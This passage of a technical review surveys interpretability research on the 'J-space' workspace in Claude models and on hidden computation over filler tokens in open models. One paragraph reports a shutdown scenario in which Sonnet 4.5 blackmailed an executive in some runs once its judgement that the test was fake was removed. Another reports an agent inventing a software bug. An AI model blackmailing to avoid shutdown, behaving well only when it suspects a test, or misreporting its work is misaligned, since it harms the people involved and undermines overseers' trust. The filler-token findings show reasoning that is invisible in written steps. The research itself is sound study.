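The model uses the J-space for only some of the information it has about a text. In one experiment, researchers gave it a Spanish passage and one of four tasks. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space at the question's tokens, the model identified the passage as French. Asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence.

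"Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readout in all four tasks, so the model can have a concept in its J-space without using it. However, the researchers made the swap at the question's tokens, so when the model continued the passage, it could have taken the language directly from the Spanish words before the question.

A second experiment used text with lines of equal width. To continue such a text, a model needs an estimate of how many characters fit on a line. Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout. When the researchers asked for the number of characters, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer to 65 but didn't move the line breaks when the model was only continuing the text. The unchanged line breaks are weak evidence by themselves, because there was little to swap. It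 is more informative that the count appears in the J-space only when a question requires it.

To test more tasks, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token across a range of layers. They spared those for tokens the model was about to produce, so that the test would affect its reasoning more than its choice of words. They described the damage as follows:

| Little or no effect | Performance well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
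|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Multi-hop questions |
| Finding an answer in a given text | Trivia questions without answer options |
| Classifying sentiment | Completing analogies |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Decoding a simple cipher |
| Picking the odd one out | Translating, summarising and writing sonnets |

When the intervention covered the widest range of layers, accuracy on multi-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to almost zero. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly, presumably because it had written down the intermediate answers.

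Anthropic's summary for general readers lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't need the J-space, but the trivia results don't fit this well. Multiple-choice questions include the answer, whereas trivia questions require the model to produce it, which may explain why the results differ. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the J-space matters for flexible tasks and not for automatic ones, but they can't predict which group a new task belongs to. They also consider defining automatic tasks as those that don't need the J-space, but then no experiment could refute the distinction.

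### Concepts held during another task

The intermediate answers described so far all helped the model produce its next few words, but Sonnet 4.5 can also hold a concept while it writes about something else. The researchers told it to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about an old painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed "arithmetic" in lower layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last layers, it showed only the end of the word the model was copying. When the researchers told the model not to think about a concept, the concept often appeared anyway.

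Some of the concepts are judgements about the situation. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that reads an executive's emails and learns that he is having an affair and is about to shut it down. Words like "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout while the model was still reading. It never attempted blackmail in 180 normal runs. After the researchers removed a group of vectors for such words, the share of runs in which it said the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Its unspoken judgement that the situation was artificial therefore contributed to its good behaviour, though it still refused on ethical grounds in most runs.

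A training experiment tested the connection between what a model would say and how it acts. The researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on written reflections about relevant ethical principles. They then tested it without interruptions on transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 vectors for ethical and reflective words raised the trained model's score to 0.22. The same removal left the untrained model at 0.25, so general damage is unlikely to explain the increase.

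### Where the workspace begins and how much it holds

Gurnee and colleagues divide the network into three regions, compared with the four stages of Lad and colleagues. In the sensory region, the first third or so of the network, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. In the workspace region, from about 38 to 92 per cent of the depth, the readouts contain concepts that stay active over several tokens. In the motor region, which comes last, they switch to showing the next token.

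The researchers drew these boundaries using the lens, so the early region could look empty because the lens fails there. To check, they ran a test that doesn't depend on the lens. They ended sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a mixture of the embeddings of two countries, and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the mixture. From about the start of the workspace region, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This shows that something changes in the model at this depth, but not that earlier layers lack concepts the model could report.

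At a typical position in the workspace region, about 25 J-lens vectors are active at once, and together they explain at most 10 per cent of the variance of the activations. Several vectors can represent one concept, so the 25 vectors represent fewer than 25 separate concepts. In another test, the model read lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, the J-lens showed only about six of the words read so far at any comma, and one or two in any single layer. When they came from one category, the J-lens showed nearly the whole list after the first few words, including words the model had not yet read. The model was apparently representing the category rather than remembering each word.

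### What the lens misses

Each J-lens vector stands for one token, so the lens can't represent a whole word that these models split into several tokens, such as "photosynthesis" or "Tchaikovsky". Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this by averaging activations from passages that lead up to a given word. They used the resulting vectors to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven, which changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German. But these vectors sometimes represent the final answer instead of the intermediate one, as the tuned lens does.

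The lens also lists active concepts, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", without showing how the model connects them. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers. They regard the J-space as an approximation of the model's actual workspace and don't know what causes a concept to enter it. They also found no evidence that processing outside the J-space is divided into separate, self-contained modules like those global workspace theory assumes in the brain.

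Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, analyse which directions the averaging favours. They find that the lens preferentially detects coherent features, along which small changes persist or grow consistently as they pass through the network. They argue that this preference explains earlier results with the lens, but take no position on whether it relates to a global workspace. The lens may therefore miss intermediate answers that the model doesn't represent consistently enough, though the swaps still show that the model uses the directions the lens finds.

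*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) examines the same averaging and finds that most of the signal comes from a small share of the position pairs. Some link a position to itself, and others involve a few positions that stand out in the text. The paper treats the remaining pairs as noise and proposes leaving them out. If that is right, the standard lens averages a useful signal with a lot of noise, and researchers could probably improve it.

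### Outside comment and independent tests

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces responses that Anthropic invited from outside experts, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the global neuronal workspace model with Jean-Pierre Changeux. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), grew out of several exchanges with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in May and June 2026. The Anthropic team was still revising its paper at the time, partly in response to their questions.

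Independent replication matters more for the experimental claims. Gurnee and colleagues published their code, and Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, repeated many of the experiments on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 64 layers:

| Experiment | Claude models | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Swap on two-hop questions | 54–70% | 52% |
| Same swap across many questions | 40% | 42% |
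| Naming a swapped item (top five outputs) | 59–88% | 69% |
| Reporting an injected concept | Majority of trials | No effect |

The two-hop result is better than it looks, because Qwen answered only 63 per cent of the questions correctly without any intervention. The result in the last row clearly failed to replicate, since even the most successful injected concept reached only rank 173 among Qwen's possible outputs. Swapping concepts that a model is already using therefore seems to work across model families, but whether a model can report an added concept may depend on how it was trained.

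Wang and Reid also tested Ouro-2.6B, a looped model that runs its 48 layers four times. The swap across many questions succeeded in 38 per cent of trials when they applied it in each of the last three loops, but in only 21 per cent when they applied it in the second loop alone. When the second-loop swap failed, the new answer rose to a median rank of 7, then fell to 44 as the original answer returned to first place. Later loops apparently recomputed the original concept from the prompt, so a failed swap doesn't prove that the model didn't use the concept.

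In a test of how many listed words each model could hold, Qwen scored less than one. Wang and Reid compare this with about 25 words in the original study, but that figure counts J-lens vectors. They also argue that the lens can't detect any concept that isn't influencing the next token. This claim is too strong, because the lens uses an average over other texts, and it could detect "nine" while Sonnet 4.5 was copying a sentence about a painting. The lens would miss a concept whose direction had little effect on later output in most contexts.

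*MicroLens* (2026) reports that swaps in the small model Gemma-3-4B-it work only where the J-lens can read the word. On factual questions, the swaps had 62 to 79 per cent of the effect of copying the whole activation. They failed for words with many senses, presumably because the lens averages them into one direction. For two-hop questions, the researchers could also distinguish places where the model used the intermediate entity from places where it was readable but unused.

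*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) provides the most direct counterexample. It examines how often a model accepts a claim after weighing evidence. At the position the researchers studied, the J-lens showed words such as "but" and "incorrectly". When they replaced the J-space component of the activation there with the one from a contrasting case, the acceptance rate stayed at 45 to 47 per cent, whether they used 5 vectors or 200. With 25 vectors, the decision didn't change on any item. When they replaced only the rest of the activation, acceptance fell to zero. A random change of the same size reduced it only to 35 per cent, so disruption alone can't explain the fall.

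This is the reverse of what Gurnee and colleagues found on two-hop questions. A possible explanation is that the model weighs this kind of evidence automatically, but that is hard to check without an independent test of what is automatic. The case for the J-space is therefore strong for intermediate answers that have a one-word name and feed into a further lookup, but much weaker for reasoning in general.

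These results support the pipeline view's claims that dependent steps run in order and that a model can pass on explicit intermediate answers. They are evidence against the idea that each step has its own separate set of components, because many parts of the network read the same representation and different tasks use it in different ways.

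## Computing over filler tokens

Claude Sonnet 4.5 could work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, so a model can compute an intermediate answer at unrelated tokens. Filler tokens are an extreme case because they have no relevant content, such as a row of dots between a question and its answer. Some recent models answer more questions correctly when the prompt includes filler tokens, and researchers have found intermediate answers at the dots in two open models.

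### What an extra position adds

A filler token, such as a dot, passes through the same layers as any other token. Attention heads can bring information from the question into its own residual stream, and MLPs can add facts. Attention heads at later positions can then read the results. Each dot therefore adds some parallel computation and a place to store the results.

Filler tokens don't add layers, and they can't bring a result from the later layers back to the lower ones as a written word does. Each dot enters at the lowest layer, as a word would, but it is the same whatever the model has computed. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) calls this "wider" parallel computation, as opposed to the deeper sequential computation of a chain of thought. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) makes a similar distinction between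 filler, which controls the width of the computation, and looping the layers, which controls its depth.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) constructed a task for which extra parallel computation is enough. The model reads a list of numbers and has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero when each digit position is added separately and carries are dropped. For example, 10, 73 and 27 do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both make 10, which counts as 0 without the carry. Attention compares positions two at a time, which makes triples difficult. But if the model adds 10 and 73 at one dot to get 83, a later layer only has to check whether the list contains 27. The model can process the other pairs at other dots at the same time.

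On lists of 12 three-digit numbers, a four-layer model with 34 million parameters got every answer right with filler dots. Without them, a model trained for five times as many steps reached 66 per cent, which is close to guessing. Models trained only on examples with dots did not learn to use them, and did no better than models without any. Models learned to use the dots when half of the training examples included the written-out sums of the pairs. When the written examples instead used steps that depended on earlier results, eight of nine models did not benefit from the dots.

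Ordinary text rarely spells out parallel calculations like this, which may be why filler tokens did not help early commercial models. Kshitij Sachan's 2023 post *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* reported no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.

### Gains without special training

More recent models benefit from filler although, as far as is known, nobody trained them to use it. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, cite Greenblatt's finding that counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18 to 34 per cent. They then measured the effect in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on four kinds of question. Each prompt had five solved examples with filler, then the question, the filler and a request for an immediate answer. Accuracy without and with filler was:

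| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54% → 72% | Not reported |
| Two-fact addition | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter position | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

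Kimi K2 was tested on an easier version of the equations. Most of the figures with filler are for the filler length that worked best, so they slightly overstate the benefit, but every length produced a significant gain on the equations. DeepSeek V3 gained least on two-fact addition, where filler corrected about 9 per cent of all answers but must also have made many correct answers wrong. A third model, Qwen 3 480B, improved from 43 to 47 per cent on letter positions and did not improve on addition.

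Filler before the question didn't help, as expected if the model uses the extra positions to work on the question, because tokens can't attend to later tokens. The filler's content mattered less than its position. Dots, numbers in order and letters in order all had similar effects on one-fact addition, while scrambled sequences did about 10 percentage points worse.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* found less consistent gains across 13 models. Counting to 100 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on multi-step arithmetic from 46 to 57 per cent and on four-digit multiplication from 72 to 82 per cent. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7 points on multiplication and nothing on arithmetic, and GLM-5 had no significant gain on either. Opus 4.6's apparent 30-point gain on arithmetic is unreliable because the model often wrote out its reasoning despite the instructions, and discarding those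 replies probably left the easier problems.

Filler can also lower accuracy. With a list of animals as filler, Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication fell from 91 per cent to almost zero, apparently because the model stopped giving short answers.

### From the question to the dots to the answer

To find out what happens at the dots, Brauer and colleagues first measured attention in DeepSeek V3. Without filler, the position that produces the answer gave up to 16 per cent of its attention to the question, with the peak in layer 40 of about 60. With filler, that share fell to 3 or 4 per cent in the same layer. The dots received 13 per cent if there were ten of them and 18 per cent if there were 100. The dots themselves attended to the question and to earlier dots. (Most of the answer position's attention went to the instructions and solved examples in every case.)

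This suggests that information moves from the question to the dots and then to the answer position. But attention weights show only where heads copy from, so Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to see what information the dots contained.

Consider the question about tungsten and carbon, whose atomic numbers are 74 and 6. The model needs both numbers before it can add them to get 80. The researchers looked at 244 such questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly with ten dots, and recorded how often the highest-ranked number at each layer and position was the right one:

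| Value | Where it was easiest to read | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| First number | The label "Filler:" before the dots, layer 50 | 79% |
| Second number | One of the dots, layer 51 | 58% |
| Sum | The answer position, layer 59 | 88% |

So the first number is readable early in the filler, the second number later, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. A Jacobian lens gave the same three places, with percentages within 2 points of these. Without filler, the sum was still readable at the answer position, but the two numbers were less clearly readable and were not in separate places.

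The prompt already contained the dots, so the model processed all of them together, one layer after another, and the order of the two numbers along the filler doesn't reflect an order in time. Both numbers were easiest to read at almost the same depth, which suggests that the model looks them up in parallel and that only the addition has to happen later. However, the lens shows where a number is most readable, so the lookups may have happened in lower layers.

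### When the sum is missing

Wrong answers on this task had a distinctive pattern. For each question, Brauer and colleagues combined the logit-lens readouts across all filler positions and the upper half of the layers. They subtracted each token's average over all questions to remove tokens that always score highly, then took the two highest-ranked numbers. The table gives the share of questions for which these two numbers included the relevant values.

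| Model | Both numbers, right answers | Both numbers, wrong answers | Sum, right answers | Sum, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 34% | 55% | 22% | 2% |
| Kimi K2 | 72% | 82% | 11% | 1% |

When the models answered incorrectly, they had usually retrieved both atomic numbers but failed to add them. Part of this pattern follows from the measure, which has only two places for three values, so the atomic numbers appear more often when the sum doesn't take one of the places. The correct sum is also, unsurprisingly, hard to find when the model is about to give a different one. The presence of both atomic numbers is more informative, because a model that could not retrieve the atomic number of tungsten would not represent 74.

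For letter-position questions about capitals, however, the capital's name appeared less often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. The figures were 48 per cent compared with 58 per cent in DeepSeek V3, and 42 per cent compared with 58 per cent in Kimi K2. Some of these errors therefore seem to occur because the model fails to retrieve the capital.

### Transplanting stored activations

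To test whether DeepSeek V3 uses what it represents at the filler dots, the researchers transplanted the KV cache entries for those positions from one question to another and left everything else unchanged. The KV cache stores the keys and values that attention heads at later positions read.

Suppose the model has to add 93 to Mozart's age at death, which was 35. The transplanted entries come from the same question about Søren Kierkegaard, who died at 42. If the answer depended entirely on the dots, it should change from 128 to 135.

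Across 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's possible outputs, but it came first in only 13 per cent of cases. On the equations, it rose from 236th to 15th place and came first in 6 per cent. Transplants changed the model's answer in 35 per cent of the equation cases, so when they had an effect, they usually disrupted the calculation without substituting the new value. By comparison, swapping an intermediate answer in Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the predicted result in 70 per cent of trials.

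The rates are probably low because the transplant leaves the original question in place. The answer position can still read "Mozart" directly, and the model gets 54 per cent of these questions right with no filler, so the dots seem to be one of several sources of information.

A further experiment makes it unlikely that the rise in rank comes only from disturbing the model. The researchers used 50 dots and pairs of two-fact questions that differed only in the first number. Transplanting all 53 filler positions, which include the label, raised the other answer by 70 places. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the lens could often read the first number raised it by 65 places, while transplanting the other 41 raised it by 12. For the second number, 16 positions accounted for 49 of 58 places. This is good evidence that the numbers matter to the answer at the positions where the lens finds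 them. Complete swaps were rare here too, at 7 per cent for the first number and 3 per cent for the second when the researchers transplanted all the filler positions.

### Filler compared with written steps

The equations allow a direct comparison with a chain of thought because each question has a fixed sequence of values. In the example from the table of tasks, ab is 51, doubling it gives 102, and subtracting 21 gives 81, the value of da. Three times da is 243, and the answer is 164. Brauer and colleagues recorded where such values appeared in DeepSeek V3 for 500 questions in each of three conditions.

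Without filler, the values all appeared at the answer position, with earlier steps in lower layers. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same layer order but spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. Filler therefore seems to spread the ordinary single-pass calculation over more positions, whereas written steps divide it among successive passes. The comparison is visual and covers only one task, and Brauer and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the model uses different algorithms.

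This result fits the theory that filler adds width and not depth, but that theory doesn't readily explain why DeepSeek V3's accuracy nearly doubled on this task. Each value in the chain depends on the one before, so parallel computation shouldn't shorten the chain. The prompts also define variables that the answer doesn't depend on, and they identify the variable to solve for only at the end. Extra positions might help the model find the right definitions, or keep several values from interfering with one another in a single vector. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

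They also don't show that the intermediate answers at the dots cause the gain. The transplants show that the model uses the dots' content when dots are present, but it might have done the same work elsewhere without them. A more direct test is to prevent the filler from attending to the question. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reports such a test on Qwen3-235B. Filler made of counting tokens raised the model's accuracy on multiplication from 57 to 61 per cent when the prompt had no solved examples, and the gain persisted when the filler couldn't attend to anything before it. In that case, the filler can't have held any part of the calculation. It may have helped by changing how the model distributes its attention, or by moving the answer further from the question.

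That gain was small and came from a different model and task, so it doesn't overturn the findings for DeepSeek V3. But it means that better accuracy with filler isn't enough to show that a model computes intermediate answers over the filler tokens.

The results for DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 support the pipeline claims that dependent steps run in order and that a model can pass on explicit intermediate answers. They are evidence against a single sequence of stages, because the model appears to retrieve two facts in parallel at different positions.
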